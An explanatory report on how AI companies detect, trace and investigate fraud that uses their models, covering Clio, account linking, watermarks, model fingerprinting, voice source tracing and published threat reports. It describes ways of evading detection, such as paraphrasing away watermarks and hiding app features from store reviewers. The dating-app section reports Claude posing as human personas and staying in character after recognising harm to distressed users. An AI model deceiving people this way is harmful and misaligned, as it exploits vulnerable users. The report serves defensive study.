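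Linking accounts can expose many that a search for harmful text would miss. The person behind the Bangladeshi fake news rotated through 29 accounts. A group of Russian freelancers who were designing an attack drone had nine, but used eight of them only for ordinary work, so judging each account by its content would have exposed only one. A fraud group could easily split its work the same way, using one account to write to victims and others to translate contracts or fix a website.

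Investigators sometimes connect accounts that have no account infrastructure in common. In one case, several users spread propaganda for an exiled Iranian opposition movement without visible coordination. They all followed the same playbook on a shared AI agent platform, and at least four worked for the movement's official media outlets. Anthropic thought the users were probably directed centrally but couldn't verify how much control anyone had.

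### Searching millions of conversations

Customers send millions of messages a day, too many for staff to read, so providers use models to summarise them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that shows analysts what large numbers of people are doing without showing individual conversations.

Clio first has a model describe each conversation, for example by its topic. It converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. The k-means algorithm uses these numbers to sort the conversations into groups. A model then gives each group a title and a summary, and the system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse from broad subjects to narrow ones.

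To protect privacy, Clio prompts the models to leave private details out of the descriptions and summaries. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. On 19,476 invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio recovered the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

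Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. A provider can detect this kind of coordination when many accounts ask for nearly the same web page, even when each conversation looks ordinary on its own.

The method has gaps for finding fraud. It groups conversations by subject, so a group about love letters would mix romance scammers with people writing sincere ones. Its privacy rules remove small groups, which may exclude a scammer with a single account. Tamkin and colleagues also left business and API customers out of their published results, so a scam chatbot running through the API would not have appeared in them.

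Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports that its investigators found cases using Clio, classifiers and hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. In one case, the operators of a recruitment fraud repeatedly asked for clumsy English to be rewritten as a native speaker would write it. Many honest job-hunters ask for the same thing, so investigators also need summaries that cover many interactions.

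In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude usage with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, along with a privacy audit in which the testers could not identify any users. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used invented medical chats and a local copy of the system to show that private details can leak into its summaries. Several other providers have built similar systems, and at least one design, URANIA, offers a formal privacy guarantee.

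### Coding the behaviour of 832 banned accounts

Investigators can also use a fixed vocabulary to describe what each account did, then compare the descriptions. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) did this for 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The study doesn't measure fraud, but its method could be applied to it.

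Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Guru and colleagues produced a summary of each account's activity and matched the techniques it mentioned to MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of hacking techniques. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. They chose addition over multiplication so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still get a meaningful score.

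The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score, with a correlation of 0.27. The kind of technique mattered more. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. In response, Anthropic updated its classifiers and expanded its probes, which are detectors that analyze a model's internal activity instead of its text.

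The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The 832 accounts were also a selective sample. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes them as a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned, limited to those with enough detail to analyse. The study has no comparison group of honest programmers, so it can't show how well any technique separates them from attackers.

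It also treats each account as a separate "actor". If some of these hackers rotated accounts as the Bangladeshi propagandist did, the 832 accounts could represent far fewer people. Techniques alone would rarely reveal this. 560 of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, so any two of those may easily belong to unrelated people. Translation requests would be similarly weak evidence that two scam accounts are linked. A rare combination of requests would be much stronger evidence.

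### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent accounts when scammers are rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 100 million accounts, and scammers run 10,000 of them. Its detector catches 90% of the scammers' accounts, which is 9,000. It wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 99.99 million, but that is 99,990 accounts. Only about 8% of the 108,990 flagged accounts belong to scammers.

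If a reviewer needs ten minutes per account, checking all the accounts would take about 18,000 hours, a year's work for roughly ten people. Banning them all without checking would ban 11 honest customers for each scammer.

Suppose the provider acts only when a flagged account also has a link to a known scam account. Half of the correctly flagged accounts have such a link, and so do 0.1% of the wrongly flagged ones. That leaves 4,500 scammers and about 100 honest customers, so about 98% of the remaining flags are right. The link's likelihood ratio, the measure used earlier for matching websites, is 500 (0.5 divided by 0.001).

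| Rule (invented numbers) | Scam accounts | Honest accounts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| Detector and a distinctive link | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| Detector and a common link | 4,500 | 5,000 | 47% |
| Distinctive link alone | 5,000 | 99,990 | 5% |

In the third row, the link is something common, like a busy VPN server, that 5% of the wrongly flagged accounts also use. More than half of the resulting bans would be mistakes. In the last row, the provider skips the detector and searches for the distinctive link among all its customers. If 0.1% of honest customers have that link by chance, almost all the matching accounts belong to honest customers, so the link is useful only after the detector has narrowed the search.

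The stricter rule also misses 55% of the scam accounts, including every one that belongs to a new group with no known history. A provider can use the rule for quick bans and still send the most suspicious of the unlinked accounts it flags to human reviewers. The rule also depends on the accuracy of the list of known scam accounts. If the provider wrongly banned a translation agency last month, each of the agency's freelancers may now appear linked to a scammer.

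### Missing records and private ones

All of these methods depend on records that the provider may have already deleted. How long providers keep data varies with the product and the customer's settings. If a provider deletes prompts after 30 days and a romance scam lasts three months, the opening messages will be gone from the logs by the time the victim goes to the police, though sign-up and payment details may remain.

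Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or outputs. The provider can still run a classifier on a request before discarding it, but investigators can't search for a sales pitch that a victim reports, even the day after the scam.

In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform sent its traffic through a zero-retention service, which hid the content from Anthropic. But its developers also used Claude outside that service and discussed their customers there, which probably gave Anthropic much of its evidence. After the bans, the platform's users still reached Claude through partners with zero retention. Anthropic concluded that offering advanced biology capabilities safely requires checking accounts and institutions and retaining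 some data. It is harder to decide whether ordinary customers should give up zero retention to make fraud easier to trace, because far more customers would lose privacy and the possible harm is smaller.

Searching for linked accounts also intrudes on privacy, because it brings innocent people's activity under review. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Providers can ask suspicious customers to prove their identity instead of reading more of their conversations. Anthropic can do this when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. However, the person who appears on camera for the check may be a captive worker rather than the fraud's operator.

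### Wrongful bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), about 16 times the 690,000 it reported for the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). These totals cover every kind of violation, including signing up from an unsupported country, and Anthropic doesn't report fraud separately.

Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number appealed. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3%. The higher rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more carefully, or that different kinds of people appealed.

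None of these percentages is the rate of wrongful bans. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of all bans, but no one appealed about 96% of the bans. Someone with thousands of throwaway accounts has little reason to contest each ban, and an honest customer may give up or switch to a competitor. To estimate the error rate, a provider would have to re-examine a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. People on its consumer plans can still export their data after a ban. But a ban based on a link to another account is particularly hard to contest, because customers who could explain what they wrote can't explain a shared server or card they have never heard of. Disclosing the link would also show scammers what the provider looks for.

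### How police obtain the records

Under OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), American police need a subpoena, court order or search warrant to get non-content data, such as a customer's name, email address and payment details. They need a warrant or its equivalent to get content, meaning what the customer typed or uploaded and what the model produced. A request must identify the account unambiguously and state the period it covers.

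Police outside the United States often have to go through their own government, which asks the American authorities for help under a treaty, though OpenAI US sometimes responds directly to a foreign order. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary serves customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland and requires an order under Irish law, so a German detective investigating a German customer would normally go through the Irish authorities.

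Police can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's records for 90 days while they get the paperwork, and can extend this by another 90. Without a request, OpenAI may routinely delete the records. OpenAI can disclose data without a court's involvement in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. This would cover few frauds, but it might cover a worker held in a scam compound. OpenAI tells users about a request before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. Fraud investigators therefore have good reason to seek an order that forbids notice, so that the operator doesn't learn of the investigation.

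Requests are increasing quickly. OpenAI received 57 requests for non-content data in the second half of 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* gives 620 for the first half of 2026. The latest detailed figures from OpenAI and Anthropic cover the second half of 2025.

| Requests received | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
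| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 non-content requests and 62 of the 75 content requests it received. Anthropic disclosed data in response to seven of its 20 non-content requests and both of its content requests. Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts. These figures include every type of crime but exclude national security orders, which the companies report separately and only in broad ranges.

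Police seem to rarely ask AI providers for help with individual scams. OpenAI received 309 requests from governments in those six months, while the FBI received about 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in all of 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the complaints will have involved other companies' models and one request can cover several accounts.

Victims who sue can also try to get records, and OpenAI (2026) has a separate procedure for civil subpoenas. But anyone who wants a provider's records has to know which provider to ask. A victim usually has only the messages, which may not reveal whether a model wrote them or which company's model it was.

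## How can anyone tell which model a scam used?

The most reliable way to tell is for a provider to find the scam's text in its own records, as in the invented case of Alder Gold's sales pitch. Models generate text partly at random, so two customers are very unlikely to get the same 200 words by chance. An outsider can't check those records. She could ask the same model for a gold pitch and get something similar, but that would only show that the model could have written the original.

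OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a case in which the company saw both the scammers' use of ChatGPT and the messages their targets received. The scammers, probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers, including one belonging to an OpenAI investigator. The investigator then received their WhatsApp messages too. When WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups, the scammers generated messages blaming the ban on a competitor's false report and wrote to the investigator again.

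The provider has to find the text in the model's output to show that the model wrote it. A customer who put a scam message in a prompt may well be an intended victim checking whether it is a scam, since OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them.

If a worker has reworded the text, the provider needs a search that tolerates small differences. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out the provider's model, because the provider may no longer have the records.

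### Labels and watermarks

Some providers label what their models produce so that outsiders can check where it came from. One system, C2PA, attaches signed metadata to a file, recording who issued it and how AI was involved. The signature makes the record hard to forge, but OpenAI warns that editing, converting or sharing a file can remove the metadata. A screenshot of a forged passport wouldn't carry the original file's record.

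A watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID makes changes to an image or a recording that people don't notice but software can detect. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) introduced a portal for checking content made with Google's AI. OpenAI now also uses SynthID on images and, since July 2026, on audio, so a SynthID watermark no longer necessarily means the content came from Google's AI. OpenAI's public checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs, but it can't yet check videos, according to a guide from the European Broadcasting Union.

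A positive result from the checker is good evidence that OpenAI's tools processed the file, but someone could have uploaded a real photo and only asked for a different background. A negative result is much less informative, because the file may predate the marks, have lost them or come from another company's model.

Text is harder to watermark because it has no pixels to adjust, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. In a simple design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model picks more often from one half. Anyone with the key can then count how often the text uses the favoured half, which should be about 50% of the time in ordinary writing. If 130 of 200 words are in the favoured half, the odds of that happening by chance are less than 1 in 50,000. With 13 of 20 words, the same proportion, the odds are about 1 in 8. SynthID uses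 a more elaborate way of choosing words, but it also needs enough text for many small preferences to add up.

Tests of text watermarks have produced widely different results. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports on a research toolkit's version of SynthID, which may perform worse than Google's own. The detector found the watermark in only about 20% of watermarked texts and falsely reported one in 5.4% of texts without it. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of less than 4, which makes it weaker evidence than the shared scam template in the earlier invented example, where the ratio was 5. Paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it.

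In *Vaporizer* (2026), by contrast, paraphrasing defeated SynthID in only 14% of cases and translation in 2 to 3%. But none of the watermarks tested in *VOW* (2026) stayed reliably detectable after paraphrasing. Differences in settings, thresholds and text length could explain much of this disagreement, and it would be unwise to base a fraud case on any one of these figures.

In many scams, the model itself translates the message, so the translation is the model's own output and can carry its watermark. The watermark can be harder to detect if the scammer translates the model's output with a different tool. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* cites an earlier test in which translation reduced SynthID's detection rate to 23%.

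Many scam messages probably have no watermark. OpenAI did not extend its provenance work to text until 5 October 2026, and then only in the EU, to comply with its AI Act. A message generated for a user in Cambodia or Nigeria may be unmarked.

Watermarks in speech can carry more information, such as a code for the source of each recording. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026) tested whether a detector could pick the right source from 10,000 candidates. The detector succeeded 93 to 95% of the time after common audio processing, but only 27 to 39% of the time after another model had reconstructed the speech. If a provider gave every customer a different code, a watermark like this could link a cloned voice to an account, but a wrong reading would point to an innocent customer.

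### Recognising a model's style

Without a watermark, an investigator can look for accidental patterns in a model's writing. One approach is to train a classifier on many samples from each of several models, so that it learns the words, punctuation and sentence patterns each tends to use. Many people online already apply a crude version of this idea when they treat the em-dash, or long dash, as a sign of AI. Scammers have noticed, and OpenAI found Cambodian operations telling ChatGPT to leave em-dashes out.

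Another approach is to run the text through several candidate models and see which one predicts its words best. Software can measure this because language models assign a probability to every possible next word. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) tried this in *AdaptPrint* with four small open-weight models. They collected 50 answers from each, all about the programming tool Docker, and found that each model's own answers were generally the most predictable to it.

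That was an easy test, with four candidates and answers to technical questions. A scam's opening text may be only a dozen words long. Suppose each word of a message is on average 5% more probable under model A than under model B. Over 200 words, that favours model A by about 17,000 to 1 (1.05^200), but over 12 words, by less than 2 to 1. The calculation also requires the models' word probabilities. Anyone can get these from a downloaded model, but commercial services often don't reveal them for text that a user supplies.

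Editing also makes the model harder to identify. If a worker drafts a message with one model and translates it with another, the final wording comes mostly from the second. Workers in scam compounds also ask models for particular voices, such as an "upper-class professional", which changes the style a classifier relies on. And a classifier that must choose from a fixed list will name one of the models on it, even when the real one is missing. For a single scam text, a classifier's result seems best treated as a hint about which provider to ask first.

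### Questioning a live bot

A scam chatbot that is still running can supply much more text, and the investigator can choose the questions. Li and colleagues built AdaptPrint for chatbots whose owners don't disclose the underlying model. AdaptPrint first writes a question that suits the bot's subject. The question must be narrow enough that one model gives much the same answer each time, but hard enough that different models answer differently.

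AdaptPrint then compares the bot with a set of known models in three ways. First, it asks the bot and the models the same question. Second, it gives each model the first part of the bot's answer and checks which continuation is closest to the rest of that answer. Third, it asks the bot and the models a follow-up question, with the earlier exchange as context. It scores how similar the answers are in meaning and in the short runs of words they share, and picks the model with the highest total.

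Li and colleagues compared AdaptPrint with three older methods, which use fixed questions. They hid each of 12 models behind 18 sets of instructions, for roles such as shopping assistant and museum guide. This produced 216 cases, each with 27 candidate models.

| Method | Right model ranked first | Right model in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| MET | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 74.1% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 76.9% |
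| AdaptPrint, one starting question | 56.0% to 65.7% | 86.6% to 89.4% |
| AdaptPrint, three starting questions | 80.6% | 92.1% |

LLMmap and ZeroPrint did better when they could study the candidate models under many different instructions beforehand, though MET did even worse. ZeroPrint then ranked the right model first 78.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for AdaptPrint on the same 12 candidates. Another drawback of fixed questions is that a bot with a narrow job may refuse them. A filter for off-topic questions rejected 133 of LLMmap's 144 attempts but only three of AdaptPrint's 54. An investigator posing as a lonely widower would also arouse suspicion by suddenly asking about computer code, so it helps to ask questions that fit the conversation.

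AdaptPrint can also decline to name a model when the top two candidates score too closely. A stricter threshold rejects more bots whose true model isn't on the list, but it also discards more correct answers. The method still partly works on models that have been retrained for a special purpose. It ranked the original model first in eight of 12 trials with two customised versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Li and colleagues put the cost of testing one bot at about four cents.

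None of the 18 roles was a scam persona, and most of the candidate models were small or inexpensive. A bot that answers every message with one flirtatious line would give AdaptPrint little to compare, and a human worker might take over halfway through the conversation. AdaptPrint also depends on one model answering throughout, so it is less reliable when a service sends different questions to different models. An 80% success rate is useful for deciding which provider to contact, but it would mean naming the wrong company in one case out of five.

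### Tracing a synthetic voice

Programs that turn text into speech leave faint traces in the sound. A classifier can learn these traces from recordings made with known systems, which researchers call source tracing. It is extremely accurate in the best conditions. In *Anchoring the Unknown*, Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026) used recordings in 51 languages and identified the right type of system, out of 110, 99.76% of the time. When their method was set to flag as unfamiliar 95% of the speech from systems it had never encountered, it wrongly flagged only about 2% of the speech from known systems.

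*Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro, 2026) reports a similar result in English. Its classifier identified the right family of systems 99.65% of the time, but the exact system only 88% of the time, since versions of the same system sound much alike. When the English-trained classifier was tested on 38 other languages, its average accuracy fell to about 60%. Much of that drop came from four families whose training recordings used a single speaker. Without those families, accuracy was about 89%, which suggests the classifier had partly learned to recognise the speaker instead of the software.

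The classifier did much worse with systems that were new to it, rejecting only 67 to 69% of their recordings as unknown. It attributed 99.7% of the recordings from one new system, Veena, to another system, Orpheus, probably because both are built on the same Llama model. A confident match could easily lead a fraud investigator to the wrong company in the same way.

The clean recordings in these tests are also unlike most evidence in fraud cases. Victims hear cloned voices over phone lines and in voice messages, which compress the sound. Shi (2026), in *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness*, measured how compression affects source tracing, using a score from 0 to 100 that counts each system equally. One classifier scored about 98 on clean speech and about 45 after heavy MP3 compression, even though it had only three to five systems to choose from. On a second set of recordings,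 the same compression lowered its score by 70 points. The gentlest compression settings had almost no effect on its score.

Scores on clean speech didn't predict which classifier would do best on compressed speech. Two classifiers that scored within about a point of each other on clean speech differed by 30 points at one compression setting. Shi also tested a scaled-down version of Neamtu and colleagues' method, which lost up to 63 points.

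Phone calls may be especially difficult. Negroni and colleagues found that for 38 of 44 families, the most useful traces lay above 3,000 Hz, and a traditional phone line carries little sound above about 3,400 Hz. Shi found that removing everything above 4,000 Hz did more damage than the loss of sound quality alone would predict. An investigator who has the original audio file, perhaps from a seized laptop, is therefore in a much better position than one who has only a recording of the call.

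Image generators also leave statistical patterns that classifiers can learn in much the same way. But scam images tend to reach investigators as resized and recompressed copies, which can blur these patterns. For images from a major provider, a surviving watermark is usually better evidence than the patterns.

### Inside the criminals' tools

Sometimes investigators can examine the software behind a scam instead of its output. A program that uses a commercial model has to contact the provider's service, so its code may contain the service's address, the model's name and an API key. With the key, the provider can look up the account that pays for the requests, though the key may be stolen. In February 2026, Google described HONESTCUE, malware whose code contains prompts that it sends to Google's Gemini model.

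Other traces identify a tool but not the model inside it. Google also examined COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a large cryptocurrency exchange to steal customers' passwords. The kit used a software component from Lovable, a service that builds websites from written instructions, and loaded its images from Lovable's servers. Its code also contained many wordy status messages, such as one about tracking a password attempt, which Google took as another sign of AI. These traces are strong evidence that the kit's makers used Lovable, but they don't show which model Lovable used to write the code.

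Criminals also buy AI services from one another, and sellers have good reason to exaggerate. The best-known brand is WormGPT, which appeared on a hacking forum in 2023. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) reports that the original was based on GPT-J, a free open-weight model from 2021, and cost €60 to €100 a month. The service closed in August 2023 after a journalist identified its creator, but other sellers took over the name.

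Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, examined two of these later versions. Customers reached both through Telegram, where one had a channel with about 7,500 members. Both wrote phishing emails on request, and both ran on existing models rather than new ones built by criminals. One used Grok, the commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. CyberScoop reports that such services are usually assembled from open-source models and other tools, so a version running directly on a commercial model stood out.

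The evidence for the Mixtral identification is stronger than the evidence for Grok. The first bot's replies named Grok as the model it ran on, but chatbots are often wrong about what they are. The second bot's standing instructions told it not to answer like "the standard Mixtral model". The seller presumably wrote those instructions and had no obvious reason to lie in them. The bot also gave technical details that fit Mixtral's design, but that design is public, so a different model could have repeated them. Simonovich was highly confident in the Mixtral finding. xAI could have checked the Grok finding against its own records, which would have been better evidence than the bot's replies.

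Google found that Xanthorox, a toolkit for writing malware and phishing messages, ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, joined together with open-source software. Its seller had advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI", but customers' requests were going to Google and other companies. Google then disabled the accounts and projects behind it.

Operators who buy access from a reseller can be just as wrong about which model they are using. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied resellers that offer cheap access to well-known models, including in countries where the providers don't sell it. They found 17 of these resellers through academic papers that had used them, and tested 24 connections sold by three of the resellers. Eleven connections failed a fingerprint test, meaning that their answers didn't match the advertised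 model, and three more differed substantially from it. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports but does not prove a model's identity, and that technical faults as well as substitution can make answers worse. They tested too few resellers to show how common substitution is across the trade. But a settings file naming GPT-5 on a scammer's seized laptop shows only which model he ordered. Police still need the reseller's or the provider's records to find out which model handled his requests.

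### Scams with several models, or a private one

Even a correct identification applies only to the material tested, and the rest of the scam may come from other models. For example, the studio behind the deceptive dating apps that ran on Claude used several providers, so any one provider's records would show only part of its work.

OpenAI ran into this limit with a Russian propaganda operation called "Stop News". The operators used ChatGPT to write video scripts, cut them into two-sentence pieces and turn each piece into instructions for a video generator. The videos appeared on TikTok and YouTube, some with an AI-generated newsreader. OpenAI could match the scripts to its own records, but it could not confirm which companies' models had made the pictures. A fraud group that makes fake celebrity endorsements could divide the work the same way. The company whose model wrote the script would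 know what the video was for, while the company whose model made the video might see only a harmless request for a man in a suit.

An operator who runs their own copy of an open-weight model controls the software and can leave out any text watermark. AdaptPrint or a similar method might still show that a live bot probably runs on a version of Llama. That would not lead investigators to a customer account, because Meta gets no logs from downloaded copies.

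If every large provider searched its records for Alder Gold's sales pitch and found nothing, the operator might have used a private model or a service that keeps no records, rewritten the text too heavily for a search to find, or hired a good writer instead of using a model.

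## What have the AI companies' published fraud cases shown, and can they be checked?

A threat report is a provider's public account of misuse that it found and stopped. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks, including propaganda and hacking groups. Fraud is a small part of what OpenAI and Anthropic publish. The most detailed fraud write-ups are five from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Google's findings on COINBAIT and Xanthorox were more about criminals' software than about the groups using it.

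### Five write-ups from OpenAI

"Wrong Number", published in June 2025, is named after a scam text that reached an OpenAI investigator. The scammers had sent a job offer to what looked like random British phone numbers. People who replied moved to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. The scammers claimed to represent companies in fields from stock trading to scooter rental, and offered more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok. That was more than 500 times the price charged by sellers OpenAI found, who sold 1,000 likes for less than $10. Recruits then had to pay a deposit or a handling fee, or buy cryptocurrency, before they could collect their supposed earnings.

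The group mostly used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese and other languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. The scammers' first messages on WhatsApp and Telegram didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models. These messages were routine enough that the scammers could paste the same lines to any recruit. ChatGPT became useful once they had to reply to what the victim wrote.

In October 2025, OpenAI described several networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria together, including the fake WhatsApp investors and the Myanmar centre with the dormitory list. One Cambodian operation had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of invented investment experts, and then social media posts in their voices. A Nigerian network asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America with advertisements and how to hide its location. It also gave ChatGPT a platform's published rules and asked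 whether its draft advertisements complied. OpenAI gave few details about the size of any one network.

In "Date Bait" (February 2026), the case with the chatbot receptionist, scammers advertised a dating and escort service called Klub Romantis to young Indonesian men, using keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". Once the chatbot had passed a man on to Telegram, automated replies and workers using ChatGPT steered him to platforms called LoveCode and SexAction, where an AI-generated feed showed messages congratulating made-up customers on winning prizes. A "mentor" pressed him to complete paid "missions", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. Once he had sent as much money as he could, the scammers blocked him. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

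In the same report, OpenAI described "False Witness", a group that preyed on people who had already lost money to a scam. The group used ChatGPT to write material for at least six fake law firms that promised to recover the losses, and some of the invented attorneys appeared at several firms. One website posed as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and its "file a complaint" button opened a Telegram account. The scammers told targets that the International Criminal Court supervised their work and that they charged nothing until they had recovered everything, but then asked for a 15% "service fee", a deposit or a consultation fee. They also used ChatGPT to produce a fake New York bar membership card and confidentiality agreements meant to stop victims from seeking help elsewhere.

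The Poipet network (July 2026), which OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. A dating persona could build trust and then introduce a gold-trading scheme. An investigator who sorted these scams by type would have treated one network as four. Users also made social media advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, promising flights, meals, visas and accommodation. OpenAI didn't explain why it located the network in or around Poipet, but the advertisements are one plausible reason.

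### Anthropic's romance-scam bot

In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot that wrote messages for romance scammers. A user could paste in a conversation and ask for a compliment to send to the target. The bot offered several companies' models, including image generators for improving profile pictures, and advertised Claude as the "high EQ" (emotionally intelligent) choice. It had more than 10,000 monthly users and supported conversations with targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. Anthropic found it through a lead from an independent researcher.

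The person who ran this bot was a supplier, and its 10,000 users may have belonged to thousands of unrelated groups or to a few large scam centres. Some may only have been curious. The number therefore measures the bot's popularity and can't be used to count scammers or victims.

The same report has three shorter cases about the trade in stolen data. A user of a Russian-language forum had Claude sort through records stolen from people's browsers and build a profile of each victim. A Spanish-speaking seller of stolen credit cards used Claude Code to build a system that rotated between three services for checking whether a card still worked. Someone else used Claude to set up a service selling synthetic identities. The details printed under that last heading repeat the card seller's case word for word, apparently because of an editing mistake, so one of the report's four fraud cases has no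 evidence.

### GTG-15001, the dating-app network

Anthropic gives many of the groups it tracks a label beginning with GTG, short for "Generative Threat Group". Each label covers activity that Anthropic attributes to one actor, whose legal name it may not know. In September 2026, Anthropic published the case of GTG-15001, an app studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to run most of the profiles on them.

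The apps advertised their members as entirely human, but about three in four profiles shown to users in the United States were AI personas, and the rest were real people. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, and users who ran out had to buy coins to continue. The studio therefore earned money when users kept talking, and did not need the single large theft that ends most romance scams.

The real people were gig workers whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid for each message, call and follow. They did what Claude couldn't, such as appearing on live video calls and following users back on social media. When a match wrote to a worker, a small model from another company generated three possible replies and the worker tapped one. If Claude was preparing an automatic reply at the same moment, the worker's choice took priority.

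| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Running the personas' conversations | Claude |
| Suggesting replies for gig workers | A small model from another provider |
| Scoring faces for attractiveness, and checking photos and voices | The same small model |
| Making profile pictures | An image-editing model |
| Live video calls and social media follows | Gig workers |
| Fake likes, fake visitors and pre-recorded "video" | The studio's own software |

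The software also kept track of which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot.

In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, roughly 500 per persona and at most about 94 for each person contacted. That is about 169,000 messages a day. To match that rate, each of the roughly 300 people in the scam-compound division that Gressel and colleagues mapped would have had to send about 560 messages a day.

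The apps' operators instructed Claude never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. These instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play app, where the model is also instructed to stay in character, which is harmless when the customer knows that the character is artificial. These operators advertised the characters as real people, but that claim did not appear in the conversations that Claude processed.

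Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a small number, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still answered as the persona. In some of these, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic did not say how many exchanges it sampled or in how many Claude identified the harm. Even so, this part of the account is easier to believe than most, because a company gains little by inventing a failure of its own product.

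The studio also deceived the app stores. Its developer documents described a special interface that appeared only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app. The studio varied the names inside each app's code so that the stores' similarity checks wouldn't link the apps. An in-app browser sent users to outside payment companies, and the studio could hide it remotely during a review.

The studio reached Claude mostly through Chinese resellers, which let it rotate through throwaway customer accounts. Some of its employees also held accounts directly. Anthropic banned both kinds of account and shared what it knew with Apple, Google and the other AI companies. It calls the case a "cousin" of the Telegram bot because the two used AI in similar ways, but it doesn't claim that the same people ran both.

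### The cases side by side

| Case | How it began | What linked the accounts | Where the operator was | Models | Indicators published | Anyone named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong Number (OpenAI) | Apparently a text to an investigator | The same fake employers in many conversations | Cambodia, "likely" | ChatGPT | Names of two fake employers | No |
| October 2025 networks (OpenAI) | Not stated, though one group texted an investigator | Not stated | Cambodia, "likely"; Myanmar, "highly likely"; Nigeria, "likely" or "very likely" | ChatGPT | None listed | No |
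| Date Bait (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Cambodia, "very likely" | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | Names of three fake services | No |
| False Witness (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Cambodia, "very likely" | ChatGPT | None listed, some screenshots | No |
| Poipet (OpenAI) | Tip from WhatsApp | Not stated | Cambodia, "very likely"; Poipet area, "likely" | ChatGPT | None listed, some shared privately | No |
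| Romance-scam bot (Anthropic) | Tip from a researcher | One Telegram bot | Possibly China, judging by language | Claude and others | The bot's Telegram handle | No |
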